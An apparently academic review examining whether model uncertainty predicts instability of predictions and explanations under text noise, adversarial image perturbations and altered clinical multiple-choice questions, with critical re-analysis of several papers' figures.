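Masking is a poor test of local instability because it removes evidence. If "artful" and "intelligent" are masked, even a perfect reader might not know whether a review is positive. Some loss of accuracy is then unavoidable, and the model's only fault is that it doesn't become uncertain enough. Typos and l33t spelling are better tests because a person can usually still read the word.

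Marjanović and colleagues suggest that the overconfidence comes from training, because the two uncertainty measures behave similarly. This inference is weak if, as is common, the dropout measure is the entropy of the average prediction. That entropy includes aleatoric as well as epistemic uncertainty, so the two measures overlap enough that they would behave similarly whatever caused the overconfidence. Mutual information would be a better check.

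The film-review results are also imprecise because they come from only 62 sentences. Each sentence accounts for 1.6 percentage points of accuracy, and an accuracy of 92 per cent has a margin of error of about 7 points. BERT's steep drop is probably too large to be due to chance, but chance could explain small differences between noise types on this dataset. The HateXplain result comes from a much larger sample.

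### Uncertainty and the plausibility of explanations

Marjanović and colleagues also tested whether uncertain predictions have less plausible explanations. They calculated Spearman's rank correlation between uncertainty and plausibility for every combination of model and saliency method. The table gives the range of these correlations, both for the original texts alone and with the damaged versions included.

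| Dataset | Predictive uncertainty, original | Predictive uncertainty, damaged included | Epistemic uncertainty, original | Epistemic uncertainty, damaged included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | −0.21 to 0.12 | −0.15 to 0.00 | −0.37 to 0.04 | −0.38 to −0.07 |
| SemEval | 0.18 to 0.25 | 0.12 to 0.17 | 0.18 to 0.25 | 0.12 to 0.17 |
| HateXplain | 0.26 to 0.57 | 0.11 to 0.45 | 0.21 to 0.57 | 0.10 to 0.45 |

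When the damaged film reviews were included, higher epistemic uncertainty was associated with maps that matched the human highlights less well. On the other two datasets, higher uncertainty of both kinds was associated with a better match, so high uncertainty does not imply a poor explanation.

None of these correlations measures instability, because a plausibility score compares one version of a text with its highlights and does not involve a second prediction. The calculation also includes only texts that the model classified correctly. It therefore leaves out every damaged text whose prediction flipped from right to wrong, and these cases matter most for the link between uncertainty and instability.

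The positive correlations also need a better explanation. Marjanović and colleagues suggest that heavy damage to HateXplain posts lowered both plausibility and uncertainty, which would make the two rise and fall together. But the correlations were already positive on the original posts, and their range was higher there than when the damaged posts were included, so the damage can't have created the relationship. They also propose that training on noisy text helps models pick out the important words when the models are uncertain. This fits the two social media datasets, but those datasets differ from film reviews in many other ways, and the experiment did not vary the amount of noise in training.

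The film-review correlations are the least certain. With 62 texts, a correlation needs to be about 0.25 in size to be clearly distinguishable from zero, and only two of the 40 values for the original reviews reach that. Including the damaged versions adds thousands of data points, but these are not independent because they all derive from the same 62 sentences. For OPT, Guided Backpropagation and InputXGradient have identical correlations to three decimal places on all three datasets, as do Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad. Different methods should rarely match so exactly, so there may be an error in the calculation or the table.

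### Stable explanations and stable predictions

The claim that robustness adds information is based on patterns across noise types and models. Integrated Gradients, InputXGradient and Guided Backpropagation generally produced less stable maps under l33t noise and more stable ones under synonyms, matching the effects of these noise types on accuracy. RoBERTa's maps were less stable under unknown-word tokens, and ELECTRA's were less stable under masking. Maps were also less stable overall on HateXplain, where accuracy was lowest. Marjanović and colleagues concluded that unstable explanations can signal poor performance when correct labels are unavailable.

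A simpler explanation is that some noise types change the text more than others. A l33t word differs from the original in most of its characters, while a keyboard typo changes only one. The larger change could disturb both the map and the prediction even if the map adds no information about individual texts. Showing that the map does add information would require something like the residual test described earlier, with map stability as the measure of fragility. A later section reports the results of such a test on other measures.

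A saliency map can also be stable when the prediction isn't. In a two-class model with a linear margin, the gradient of the probability is $p(1-p)\,w$, where $w$ is a fixed list of weights. Perturbing the input changes only the factor $p(1-p)$, so the maps before and after are proportional and have a correlation of exactly 1, even if the prediction flips. Changes in the plain gradient map reflect the curvature of the model's output, whereas a flip depends on the margin and the slope.

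A small change to the input can also shift the explanation drastically while barely affecting the prediction, which Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018) call second-order sensitivity. In *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, they removed the least important words one at a time from the question "What company won free advertisement due to QuickBooks contest?" After one removal, "advertisement" was the most important word on the map. After the next, it was the least important, although the model's answer had not changed. They also cite research on images by Ghorbani and colleagues (2017), who found that the fragility of an explanation is separate from that of the prediction.

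A stable map can be a sign that the method is insensitive. SmoothGrad produced the most stable maps for GPT-2 and OPT, but those maps agreed poorly with the human highlights even before the inputs were perturbed. It averages over noisy copies of the input, which smooths out differences that might reveal an unstable model. Marjanović and colleagues prefer Integrated Gradients for this reason, but it was more robust only on the three smaller models. They didn't test any model with more than a billion parameters, because gradient-based explanations take a lot of computation at that size.

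Measuring map robustness also takes more computation than comparing the model's predictions directly. Computing the second map requires running the model on the perturbed text, and that run already shows whether the prediction flipped and how far its probabilities moved. The extra computation is worthwhile only if map robustness predicts errors better than this comparison does.

### The argument from the decision boundary

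Marjanović and colleagues also argue on theoretical grounds that robustness should be informative. Methods such as Monte Carlo dropout shift the boundary between a model's classes by disturbing the model. Perturbing the text moves the input relative to that boundary. Both should show whether a prediction is close to the boundary, and perturbing the text might still work when the usual uncertainty measures are overconfident.

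A linear model shows how far this argument holds. Suppose the margin is $m = w \cdot x$ and dropout acts roughly like random noise of size $\sigma$ in each weight. The margin then has a standard deviation of $\sigma\|x\|$. If noise of the same size is added to each coordinate of the input instead, the standard deviation is $\sigma\|w\|$. A small margin makes a flip more likely in both cases, so the two methods partly agree.

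Weight noise and input noise can still rank inputs differently. Suppose two inputs have a margin of 2, one with length 1 and the other with length 10, and that $\sigma$ is 0.2 and $\|w\|$ is 5. Noise in the weights almost never flips the prediction for the shorter input, but flips it for the longer one about 16 per cent of the time. Noise in the input flips each about 2 per cent of the time. Perturbing the input can thus provide information that perturbing the model does not, though that information may or may not concern correctness.

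This is a good reason to count flipped predictions, or to measure changes in the output, under realistic noise. The same reasoning doesn't justify correlating saliency maps, because the linear model's gradient maps stay perfectly correlated however close the input is to the boundary. The experiment produced the predictions needed to count flips, but the paper doesn't report the count.

### Confidence on meaningless text

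Marjanović and colleagues contrast their results with two earlier papers, which they cite as finding that confidence increases on heavily perturbed text. In both papers, however, average confidence usually fell slightly, though it stayed high.

Feng and colleagues repeatedly removed the least important word from an input as long as the prediction stayed the same. They tested models for reading comprehension, for judging whether one sentence follows from another, and for answering questions about images. On average, one or two words remained. In one case, the question "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" shrank to "did". The model still gave the correct answer, and its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91. Over whole datasets, however, confidence rose only for the questions about images and fell slightly on the other two tasks. People could no longer make sense of the shortened inputs, and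 their score on the reading-comprehension questions dropped from 81 to 32.

This result is partly a product of the procedure, which discards any removal that changes the prediction, so the prediction is the same for every reduced input. At each step, the procedure also favours removing the words whose loss should lower confidence least. The result shows that some nonsense inputs close to ordinary ones receive confident predictions, but it does not show how confidence responds to typical damage.

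Gupta, Kvernadze and Srikumar (2021), in *BERT & Family Eat Word Salad*, applied nine transformations that destroy a text's meaning, such as shuffling its words, sorting them alphabetically or dropping the least important half. They did not select for stable predictions. RoBERTa's average confidence fell from 98.3 per cent on intact examples from MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs, to 94.6 per cent on the destroyed versions. On film reviews it fell from 99.8 to 99.1 per cent. Average confidence fell on all five datasets, although some individual transformations raised it. On pairs of questions, for example, reducing one question to a single word copied from the other raised it from 98.9 to 99.9 per cent.

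The predictions were also surprisingly stable. RoBERTa kept 79 per cent of its predictions on MNLI and 85 per cent on film reviews after the text was shuffled, where random agreement would be 33 and 50 per cent. High confidence therefore often correctly indicated that a prediction would not change, but it did not indicate that the text had stopped making sense. Low uncertainty on nonsense is evidence that a model is too stable.

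The same figures nevertheless imply that many confident predictions flipped. Average confidence on the intact film reviews was 99.75 per cent, so at most 2.5 per cent of the sentences can have had a confidence of 90 per cent or less, since a larger share would have pulled the average lower. Shuffling changed 15.2 per cent of the predictions, so at least 12.7 per cent of all predictions must have flipped from a baseline confidence above 90 per cent. These predictions were confident but fragile, although shuffling is a large perturbation.

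Gupta and colleagues also found that calibration did not help, but their test could not have shown a benefit from temperature scaling, because it measured how often the predictions on intact and destroyed text agreed, and temperature scaling never changes a prediction. The small differences in their figures must come from something else, such as new random shuffles. More relevantly, a confidence threshold set after temperature scaling caught only 29 to 58 per cent of the meaningless inputs.

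Training on damaged text worked much better. When Gupta and colleagues trained RoBERTa to have high entropy on destroyed examples, a threshold detected 89 to 99 per cent of them. Training it to assign meaningless text to an additional class detected 95 to nearly 100 per cent, with little loss of accuracy on intact text. Detection did not always extend to new kinds of damage. A model trained on shuffled text detected nearly all sorted text, but only a third of the texts with half their words dropped. The link between uncertainty and damage therefore depends partly on the training data.

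### Language models given corrupted text

Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026) extended these comparisons from classifiers to models that generate text. In *How Perturbations Propagate*, they corrupted 300 Wikipedia passages and gave them to four sizes of GPT-2 and two Qwen2.5 models. They measured how much the generated text changed by counting the edits needed to turn the original output into the new one, scaled from 0 to 1. They also measured negative log-likelihood, which is high when the model assigns a low probability to the tokens that occur.

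The change in output and the negative log-likelihood often diverged. Replacing 30 per cent of tokens or words changed the smallest GPT-2 model's output by almost the same amount, 0.58 and 0.57, but the negative log-likelihood was 8.6 for tokens and 7.4 for words. The divergence was clearer with random character noise. When the noise increased from 30 to 50 per cent of characters, the change in output grew from 0.88 to 0.93, while the negative log-likelihood fell from 7.2 to 6.7. This means the average probability (a geometric mean) of the actual tokens rose from about 1 in 1,360 to 1 in 840. Perhaps the model adapts to garbled text and assigns a higher probability to further garbled text.

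This result is consistent with the HateXplain finding, where heavier damage could also lower uncertainty, but it is not a direct replication. Negative log-likelihood measures how little probability the model assigned to particular tokens, not how widely it spread probability across tokens, so it can be high even when the model confidently predicted a different token. The edit count also includes harmless rewordings. Chan and colleagues report averages for each type of noise, so their results don't show whether uncertainty on an individual passage predicts how much the output for that passage will change.

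In another comparison, negative log-likelihood and the change in output rose together. When replacements were chosen to do the most damage rather than at random for the same positions, the smallest GPT-2 model's negative log-likelihood was 11.0 instead of 8.5, and the change in its output was 0.64 instead of 0.57. Both measures were higher for the damaging replacements in all six models at both noise levels tested. The relationship between a confidence-like measure and instability therefore depends on the kind of perturbation as well as its strength.

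Noise levels are also hard to compare across papers. In the classifier experiment, a 30 per cent rate of keyboard typos would alter one character in 30 per cent of the words. Chan and colleagues apply the rate to individual characters, which damages most words of ordinary length. The software tool *perturber* (2026) provides standard definitions of 68 text perturbations, so that researchers don't each have to implement their own. The paper introducing it cites Romanou and colleagues (2026), who found that perturbations that preserve meaning lowered the accuracy of language models by up to 12 per cent, so typos and rewording are not just a problem for the small classifiers of a few years ago.

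How far a perturbation moves a model's hidden states is not enough to predict whether the answer will change. Marjanović and colleagues suggest that synonyms do little harm because they leave the hidden states almost unchanged. But *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics* (2026) points out that two rewrites can both shift the hidden states a long way while only one changes the answer.

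## Image classifiers under adversarial perturbation

Pixels vary almost continuously, so researchers can measure how much an image must change before its prediction flips. They usually do this with adversarial examples, which are images altered to change a classifier's prediction in ways too small for a person to notice. For example, a classifier may label a photograph of a cat as a dog after changes that a person can't see. The change to each pixel is tiny, but the changes all reduce the margin, so their effects add up. The effects of random changes of the same size mostly cancel out.

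### Grouping images by how easily they flip

In *Improving Calibration through the Relationship with Adversarial Robustness*, Qin, Wang and colleagues (2020) ran an early direct test of whether instability indicates overconfident predictions. They reasoned that images whose predicted class is easily flipped lie close to a decision boundary, where a model should be unsure. They expected confidence to exceed accuracy most on these images because neural networks are often overconfident.

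Qin and colleagues tested three ordinary classifiers. A ResNet-29 had an accuracy of 91.4 per cent on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in 10 classes. A Wide ResNet reached 79.2 per cent on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, and a ResNet-101 reached 77.7 per cent on ImageNet, which has 1,000. For each test image, they searched for the smallest change that flipped the prediction. They sorted the images by the size of that change, split them into ten equal groups, and compared confidence with accuracy on the unaltered images in each group.

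Accuracy and confidence were both lower in groups of images whose predicted labels were easier to flip, so baseline uncertainty partly indicated instability. But confidence fell less than accuracy, and expected calibration error (ECE) was generally highest among the most fragile images and close to zero among the most robust. ImageNet was a partial exception, because its most fragile tenth was relatively well calibrated. Qin and colleagues suggest that the larger training set reduced overfitting, but they didn't test this.

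Networks trained from different random starting points also disagreed more on fragile images. Such disagreement is a common estimate of epistemic uncertainty, so this is another sign that uncertainty and instability occur together.

The grouping doesn't hold confidence constant, however. Suppose a model is right 98 per cent of the time at a confidence of 0.99 and 50 per cent of the time at a confidence of 0.70. A fragile group with equal numbers of both has an average confidence of 0.845 and an accuracy of 0.74, a gap of 10.5 percentage points. A robust group with only the more confident predictions has a gap of 1 point. The fragile group is far more overconfident, even though fragility adds no information about accuracy beyond the confidence score. Bennette and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing images with the same confidence.

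### Softer labels for fragile images

Qin and colleagues then used the groups to adjust label smoothing. Ordinary training tells a network to give the correct class a probability of 1. Label smoothing lowers that target to

$$t = 1 - \epsilon + \frac{\epsilon}{K}$$

where $K$ is the number of classes, and gives each other class a target of $\epsilon/K$. With ten classes and an $\epsilon$ of 0.05, the targets are 0.955 for the correct class and 0.005 for each of the others.

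Each of the ten groups had its own target. After every pass through the training data, Qin and colleagues measured confidence and accuracy on the matching group of held-out images and updated the target:

$$t_{\mathrm{new}} = t - \alpha\,(\mathrm{conf} - \mathrm{acc})$$

With $\alpha = 0.005$, the target for a group with a confidence of 0.90 and an accuracy of 0.70 falls by 0.001, so more overconfident groups get softer labels. Qin and colleagues grouped the training images by how small a perturbation could change the predicted class rather than by confidence, because a network can become almost fully confident on all the training images while the perturbation sizes still differ.

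The table gives the ECE in percentage points. The corrupted images have ordinary damage, such as blur, noise or simulated weather.

| Training method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Corrupted CIFAR-10 | Corrupted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary labels | 2.49 | 6.11 | 16.7 | 10.7 |
| Fixed label smoothing | 1.07 | 2.76 | 10.1 | 8.1 |
| Adaptive smoothing, one group | 1.23 | 2.65 | 9.6 | 8.0 |
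| Adaptive smoothing, ten groups | 0.64 | 2.27 | 6.4 | 6.9 |

The last two rows differ only in whether smoothing was grouped by fragility. Grouping nearly halved the ECE on CIFAR-10 and cut it by a third on the corrupted version, but by only about 14 per cent on CIFAR-100 and corrupted ImageNet. Temperature scaling, which takes less computation, was competitive on corrupted CIFAR-100. Its ECE was 14.0, against 14.2 for the grouped method with distances computed once in advance and 13.2 with distances recomputed during training. On corrupted ImageNet, an ensemble of five ordinary networks had an ECE of 4.2, compared with 6.9 for a single network with grouped smoothing.

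These gains show that fragility is useful for choosing training labels, but they do not show whether it reveals errors that confidence misses. A stricter comparison would group the training images by the confidence of a network that had not trained on them, then check whether grouping by fragility still worked better.

### Uncertainty on the altered images

Smith and Gal (2018), in *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection*, measured uncertainty after the attack instead of before it, to test whether high uncertainty could be used to detect altered images. They ran a ResNet cat-versus-dog classifier 20 times per image with Monte Carlo dropout. The table gives the AUROC for separating adversarial images from a mixture of ordinary images and images with random noise.

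| Attack | Entropy, no dropout | Entropy, with dropout | Mutual information, with dropout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many small steps (two methods) | 0.30–0.35 | 0.05–0.07 | 0.66–0.73 |
| One step | 0.44–0.50 | 0.43–0.48 | 0.53–0.56 |

AUROC values below 0.5 mean that the adversarial images tended to have lower entropy than the others. An attack raises the probability of the wrong class, and if it continues after the predicted label changes, the model becomes confident in the wrong answer. An AUROC of 0.07 is far from chance, and a detector that flagged unusually low entropy would have scored 0.93 on the same images, although Smith and Gal conclude that only mutual information is useful. But an attacker could easily evade this detector by stopping just past the decision boundary, where entropy is high.

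Entropy also raises false alarms on ordinary images that are ambiguous. Smith and Gal showed this by generating images between two handwritten digits in two ways. Realistic intermediate digits had high entropy but little change in mutual information, because the copies of the network made similarly uncertain predictions. Blending the pixels of two digits produced unrealistic images on which the copies' predictions differed, so mutual information rose as well.

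Mutual information, however, can never exceed the entropy of the average prediction. If that prediction gives one of two classes a probability of 0.99, mutual information is at most 0.056. An attack that makes the copies of the network confident enough in the same wrong answer therefore keeps mutual information too low to flag the input. Smith and Gal also found "holes" in a dropout network's uncertainty, where the network confidently classified meaningless images as digits. Combining several separately trained dropout networks filled some of these holes.

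Mutual information was also near chance for the one-step attack, which changed only about 55 per cent of the dropout network's predictions. Removing the failed attacks lowered the AUROC to between 0.49 and 0.50, so mutual information did not detect the successful ones either, although Smith and Gal suspect that the low success rate is related to the difficulty of detection. Similarly, *On Information-Theoretic Measures of Predictive Uncertainty* (2024) reports that measures of epistemic uncertainty performed worse than the alternatives on a one-step attack and best on an attack with many steps. How well an uncertainty measure detects adversarial images therefore depends on the attack.

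### Changing confidence without changing the prediction

*Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy* (Galil and El-Yaniv, 2021) presents an attack that changes a classifier's confidence without changing any predicted label. The attack lowers confidence on correctly classified images by moving them towards the decision boundary without crossing it, and raises confidence on misclassified images by moving them away from the boundary. The attacker needs the correct labels, or a good substitute, to know which way to move each image.

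Galil and El-Yaniv measured the damage by averaging the error rate among the most confident predictions over every possible confidence cutoff. For an EfficientNet on ImageNet, this average rose from 6.9 to 55.3 per cent when they changed each pixel by at most 0.5 per cent of the brightness range. After the attack, nearly all of the most confident 20 per cent of predictions were wrong, although overall accuracy stayed at 77.67 per cent.

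That attack used full access to the model. Changes designed on other networks instead produced an average error of 18.5 per cent. With full access, changes a tenth as large produced an error of 29.2 per cent. But an ordinary image file stores 256 brightness levels, and these smaller changes are about an eighth of a level, so saving the image would round them away.

Other measures of uncertainty were also vulnerable. With full access, the attack raised the average error from 6.4 to 52.3 per cent for an ensemble of five ResNet-50 networks. It raised the error from 12.0 to 62.4 per cent for a MobileNet whose predictions were ranked by how much their probabilities varied under dropout, an estimate of epistemic uncertainty.

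This attack changes no predicted labels, so counting label flips would show no instability, while the average change in the output distribution would be large. Under the attack, confidence no longer indicates whether a prediction is correct, but it may still indicate how close an image is to a flip, because the attack moves correctly classified images closer to the decision boundary and lowers their confidence.

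### Adversarially trained and more recent models

Adversarial training adds adversarial examples to a network's training data so that the network learns to classify them correctly. This makes predictions harder to flip but may not protect confidence. Galil and El-Yaniv tested an EfficientNet trained this way and found no significant protection. With changes of up to 0.5 per cent of the brightness range, its average error reached 57.0 per cent, slightly above the ordinary network's. There was some protection against changes a tenth as large, with which its average error reached 14.5 per cent, about half the ordinary network's.

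*On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks* (2024) argues that adversarial training should help against attacks that lower confidence, because entropy rises near the boundary and training keeps images from reaching it. This reasoning doesn't apply to attacks that raise confidence, which move images away from the boundary. It is also limited for attacks that lower confidence, because they can succeed without changing the predicted class. For example, an attack that lowers a two-class margin from 4 to 0.2 leaves the prediction unchanged but reduces its confidence from 0.98 to 0.55.

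Ngnawé and colleagues found that the margin closely tracked the size of the perturbation needed to flip a prediction in almost all the adversarially trained models they tested. For these models, they could also estimate accuracy under attack by attacking only a small subset of the test images. Their results concern which predictions flip and do not show whether fragile ones are overconfident.

*Robustness Meets Uncertainty* (Sournac, Ben Jmaa and Braeckeveldt, 2026) compares six existing adversarial training methods and finds that higher accuracy under attack did not reliably bring better uncertainty estimates. Its main score is the share of all images that the model accepts but misclassifies, averaged over every uncertainty cutoff. Averaged over ordinary and attacked CIFAR-10 images, one newer method was more accurate than standard adversarial training (69.90 against 68.05 per cent) but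 had a slightly worse score (8.00 against 7.85). Higher accuracy alone would have improved the score, so the newer method's uncertainty estimates must have ranked errors above correct predictions less reliably.

In Sournac and colleagues' results, uncertainty still seems to separate right from wrong predictions under attack, although they also write that it no longer does. In one of their tests, standard adversarial training had an accuracy of 51.6 per cent under attack and a score of 12.3 per cent. With an error rate of $e$, a perfect ranking scores $e^2/2$, or 11.7 per cent here, and a random ranking scores $e/2$, or 24.2 per cent, so the actual score is close to perfect. The most confident predictions still included too many errors for applications that require a low error rate. To keep errors to 5 per cent of accepted predictions, one of the better methods could accept only 26 per cent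 of the attacked images, whereas a perfect ranking would have allowed about 55 per cent.

Adversarial training does not reliably improve calibration. Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues (2025) compared 326 ImageNet models in *Beyond Accuracy* and found that adversarial training tended to increase calibration error. They contrast this with Grabinski and colleagues (2022), who found better calibration in adversarially trained ResNets. Some newer methods therefore treat uncertainty as a separate training goal. Sournac and colleagues trained networks to keep both their predictions and their uncertainty stable, which improved the average accuracy to 71.84 per cent and the score to 6.52. *Calibrating Uncertainty for Zero-Shot Adversarial CLIP* (2025) reports that calibrating the uncertainty of CLIP, a model that matches images with text, improved its accuracy and calibration under attack.

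A guarantee that an attack won't change the predicted class does little to limit how much the attack can change the model's confidence. *CalCErt* (2026), which proposes guarantees for the calibration of medical image classifiers under attack, points out that a model can stay correct while becoming severely overconfident or underconfident.

Sournac et al. and Hesse et al. compare whole models, so their results do not establish whether a current model is most overconfident on the images where it is most fragile. Answering that would require repeating the ten-group test on current models, preferably with confidence held constant.

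### Deliberate changes and ordinary noise

A classifier's prediction for an image can be very fragile under attack but stable under ordinary noise, because random noise rarely points in the most damaging direction. *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓ_p and Gaussian noise* (2018) proves that, for linear classifiers with randomly chosen weights, this gap grows with the square root of the number of input values. That square root is about 55 for a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels and about 388 for one of 224 by 224.

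The number of nearby decision boundaries also affects how often random noise changes a classifier's prediction. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5 in every direction, the prediction for an image with one straight boundary at a distance of 1 flips in 2.3 per cent of draws. With nine such boundaries at right angles, it flips in 19 per cent, although an attacker would have to move the image the same distance in both cases. Han and colleagues found that boundaries in real classifiers are far from perpendicular, so the difference would usually be smaller. They also found that estimating the share of flips directly took around 10,000 noisy copies per image on small networks, and they developed a faster approximation based on margins and slopes.

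In experiments by Sournac and colleagues, attacks reduced accuracy much more than ordinary corruption did. With standard adversarial training, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 85.1 per cent on clean images to 76.1 per cent on corrupted ones and 51.6 per cent under attack. Hesse and colleagues found that training on a larger dataset made transformers, a common type of network, more robust to corruption but less robust to attack.

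Qin and colleagues grouped training images by how large an adversarial perturbation it took to change the predicted class, and smoothed the labels by group. This improved calibration under ordinary corruptions such as blur, noise and weather. The result suggests some overlap between the images most fragile under attack and those whose predictions change under ordinary noise, but it doesn't establish it, because they measured calibration rather than changes in prediction.

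## Clinical image questions with a "none of the options" answer

Fazla and colleagues experimented with vision-language models, which take an image and text as input and write an answer. They found that uncertainty gives some warning of flips but then rises too little.

### One question and two changes

The test set has 1,680 multiple-choice questions about medical images, with two to five options each. It covers eight kinds of image, including MRI scans, X-rays and microscope images of tissue, with 210 questions on each. The twelve models are nine general-purpose open models, two versions of MedGemma, which Google trained on medical material, and OpenAI's proprietary GPT-4.1-Mini. Accuracy was low, ranging from 33.9 per cent for Molmo-7B to 47.0 per cent for Qwen2.5-VL-72B.

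One question asks for the severity of the diabetic retinopathy (retinal damage caused by diabetes) in a picture. Suppose the damage is mild, so B is the right answer. The table shows the original options and the two changes.

| Option | Original | "None" added | Right answer replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | No retinopathy | No retinopathy | No retinopathy |
| B | **Mild nonproliferative** | **Mild nonproliferative** | **None of the options is correct** |
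| C | Advanced proliferative | Advanced proliferative | Advanced proliferative |
| D | Very severe nonproliferative | Very severe nonproliferative | Very severe nonproliferative |
| E | | None of the options is correct | |

Fazla and colleagues compared eight measures of uncertainty. Five are the token-probability and sampling measures described earlier. Two others turn the sampled responses into vectors and measure how far apart they are, and the last is the entropy of the sampled responses' probabilities. No measure was best at everything. Answer-token uncertainty, which is based on the probability of the chosen option's letter, was usually among the best at separating right answers from wrong ones, but it was also among the worst calibrated in several models.

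### Uncertainty after the change

Adding a "none of the options" answer lowered accuracy by 0.4 to 6.8 percentage points and had little effect on calibration in most cases. The two models that lost the most accuracy, Qwen2.5-VL-72B and GPT-4.1-Mini, also became much more uncertain by some measures. Their disagreement scores rose by 18 and 22 points on a scale of 0 to 100, and the expected calibration error (ECE) computed from those scores improved by 5 and 11 points. This does not show that the models detected their mistakes. Fazla and colleagues point out that a longer list of options naturally increases uncertainty, and an overconfident model becomes better calibrated whenever its confidence drops.

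Replacing the right answer lowered accuracy by 12.3 to 32.7 points. Molmo-7B's accuracy fell to 1.6 per cent. ECE rose by 2.5 to 38.7 points across all 96 combinations of model and measure.

Average uncertainty rose after this change in 56 of the 96 combinations, but by more than 5 points in only 20 and never by more than 11.8. Fazla and colleagues write that it rarely rose, which slightly overstates their results. The disagreement score for Qwen2.5-VL-72B came closest to matching the drop in accuracy, rising by 11.3 points while accuracy fell by 15.6. For Molmo-7B, uncertainty fell on all eight measures.

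After the replacement, answer-token uncertainty also became worse at separating right answers from wrong ones on this task. Its AUROC fell in all twelve models, and in eight it fell below 0.5. In those eight, the answers that correctly chose "none" tended to be less confident than the wrong diagnoses. If a hospital used one of these eight models and sent its uncertain answers to a clinician, the clinician would mostly check correct rejections and miss the wrong diagnoses.

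Damage to the image can also fail to lower a model's confidence. Nam, Fensore and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Cross-Signal Coherence in Mammography Vision-Language Models*, asked four models to state their confidence in each option for questions about mammograms. They then replaced the mammogram with an unrelated photograph or a blank grey picture, or removed it. Stated confidence did not fall, even though the models no longer had any evidence for their answers.

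However, disagreement between sampled responses often does increase when images are damaged. *VLM-UQBench* (2026), a benchmark of uncertainty in vision-language models, compares the rise in uncertainty under perturbation with the difference between two sets of ten answers to the same clean input. Uncertainty rose by more than this sampling noise in 112 of 168 combinations of model, dataset and image perturbation. It did so in about half of the 120 combinations with altered text, but in only 10 to 14 of the 40 that altered the relation between image and text. Replacing the right option is most similar to this last kind of perturbation, because the image stays intact but no longer matches any of the diagnoses offered.

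### Which right answers turn wrong

Fazla and colleagues tested whether baseline uncertainty predicts flips by taking the answers that were right on the original question and checking which became wrong. For seven of the twelve models, the table gives the share of these answers that flipped and the AUROC of answer-token uncertainty for predicting the flips.

| Model | Turned wrong, "none" added | AUROC | Turned wrong, right answer replaced | AUROC |
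|---|---|---|---|---|
| Molmo-7B | 15.1% | 0.69 | 97.3% | 0.66 |
| LLaVA-v1.6-7B | 23.7% | 0.86 | 76.8% | 0.58 |
| LLaVA-OV-8B | 30.9% | 0.80 | 78.0% | 0.69 |
| MedGemma-27B | 20.0% | 0.67 | 79.8% | 0.67 |
| LLaVA-v1.6-34B | 18.3% | 0.86 | 80.5% | 0.69 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 25.1% | 0.80 | 60.0% | 0.65 |
| GPT-4.1-Mini | 29.3% | 0.77 | 55.5% | 0.63 |

Across the twelve models, the AUROC ranged from 0.67 to 0.87 when "none" was added and from 0.58 to 0.77 when it replaced the right answer. Every model had a lower AUROC with the replacement, though the difference was negligible for MedGemma-27B.

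In all twelve models, answer-token uncertainty was also better at predicting which answers would flip when "none" was added than at detecting errors, its usual use. In Molmo-72B, for instance, the AUROC was 0.87 for predicting flips and 0.60 for distinguishing right from wrong answers on the original questions. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the first covers only answers that were initially correct. Even so, low uncertainty in these models is a better sign that an answer will stay the same when an option is added than that the answer is correct.

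Other measures were less dependable. Disagreement among samples usually came close to answer-token uncertainty and did better in Molmo-7B (0.80 against 0.69) and MedGemma-27B (0.73 against 0.67). But in MedGemma-4B it reached only 0.58, against 0.81 for answer-token uncertainty. The largest token uncertainty in the response was no better than chance in Molmo-72B when "none" was added. In MedGemma-27B, its AUROC was 0.35 when "none" replaced the right answer, so the answers that turned wrong tended to be the more confident ones. In GPT-4.1-Mini, the two measures based on vectors hardly differed between answers that flipped and answers that didn't, even though they carried some information about correctness.

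The success of answer-token uncertainty is useful in practice because the measure can be computed from a single response. But to keep the comparison fair, Fazla and colleagues generated ten responses per question for every measure, even those that don't need ten. A hospital that used only one response might get a noisier estimate.

Uncertainty may predict flipped answers partly because of sampling, rather than because of the added option. Accuracy was based on a majority vote over sampled responses, and a close vote can change when the same question is asked again. If a model picks one option 55 per cent of the time and another 45 per cent, the less likely option wins 38 per cent of ten-response votes, with ties split at random. With probabilities of 90 and 10 per cent, it wins about once in a thousand votes. Uncertain answers would therefore flip more often even if the change to the question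 had no effect. An experimenter could measure this by asking the unaltered questions twice, then subtract the flips that occur anyway, much as *VLM-UQBench* does for the level of uncertainty.

### The figure of 4.41

Fazla and colleagues also compared the groups' average uncertainties. For Qwen2.5-VL-72B, they give a value of 4.41 for the disagreement scores of right answers that turned wrong when "none" was added, compared with the average for all initially right answers. This must be a relative difference rather than a ratio, because the corresponding value for the answers that stayed right is −0.31, and a ratio of two disagreement scores cannot be negative. The answers that turned wrong therefore had 5.41 times the average disagreement.

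This value is inconsistent with the flip rate of 25.1 per cent. If a quarter of the answers had 5.41 times the average disagreement, they alone would make the average 1.36 times its actual value. The values 4.41 and −0.31 average to zero only if about 6.6 per cent of the right answers flipped. The published group sizes give a third rate, 82 out of 598, or 13.7 per cent. Those groups add up to 1,184 answers for this model and 2,102 for GPT-4.1-Mini, although there were 1,680 questions. The analyses may have counted repeated or reordered versions of a question differently. In every analysis, flipped answers had higher baseline uncertainty, but the size of the difference is unreliable.

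Baseline uncertainty also partly predicted flips that corrected a mistake. Among Qwen2.5-VL-72B's originally wrong answers, those that became right when "none" was added had about twice the average disagreement.

### Picking out individual answers

A real average difference between groups can still be too small to identify individual cases. Fazla and colleagues suggest that baseline uncertainty could help decide which answers to withhold or send for review, but they leave to future work whether it can predict individual flips. Even with an AUROC of 0.80, if each answer that flips is paired with each one that doesn't, the answer that flips is the less uncertain of the two in one pair out of five.

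Average precision, used earlier for saliency maps, better shows how useful the warnings would be if a clinician checked the most uncertain answers first. For LLaVA-v1.6-34B with "none" added, answer-token uncertainty scored 54 per cent, against 18 per cent for a random order. That would help a clinician decide what to check first, although nearly half the warnings would be false. When the right answer was replaced, the score was 86 per cent, but a random order would have scored 81 per cent because most of the model's right answers became wrong.

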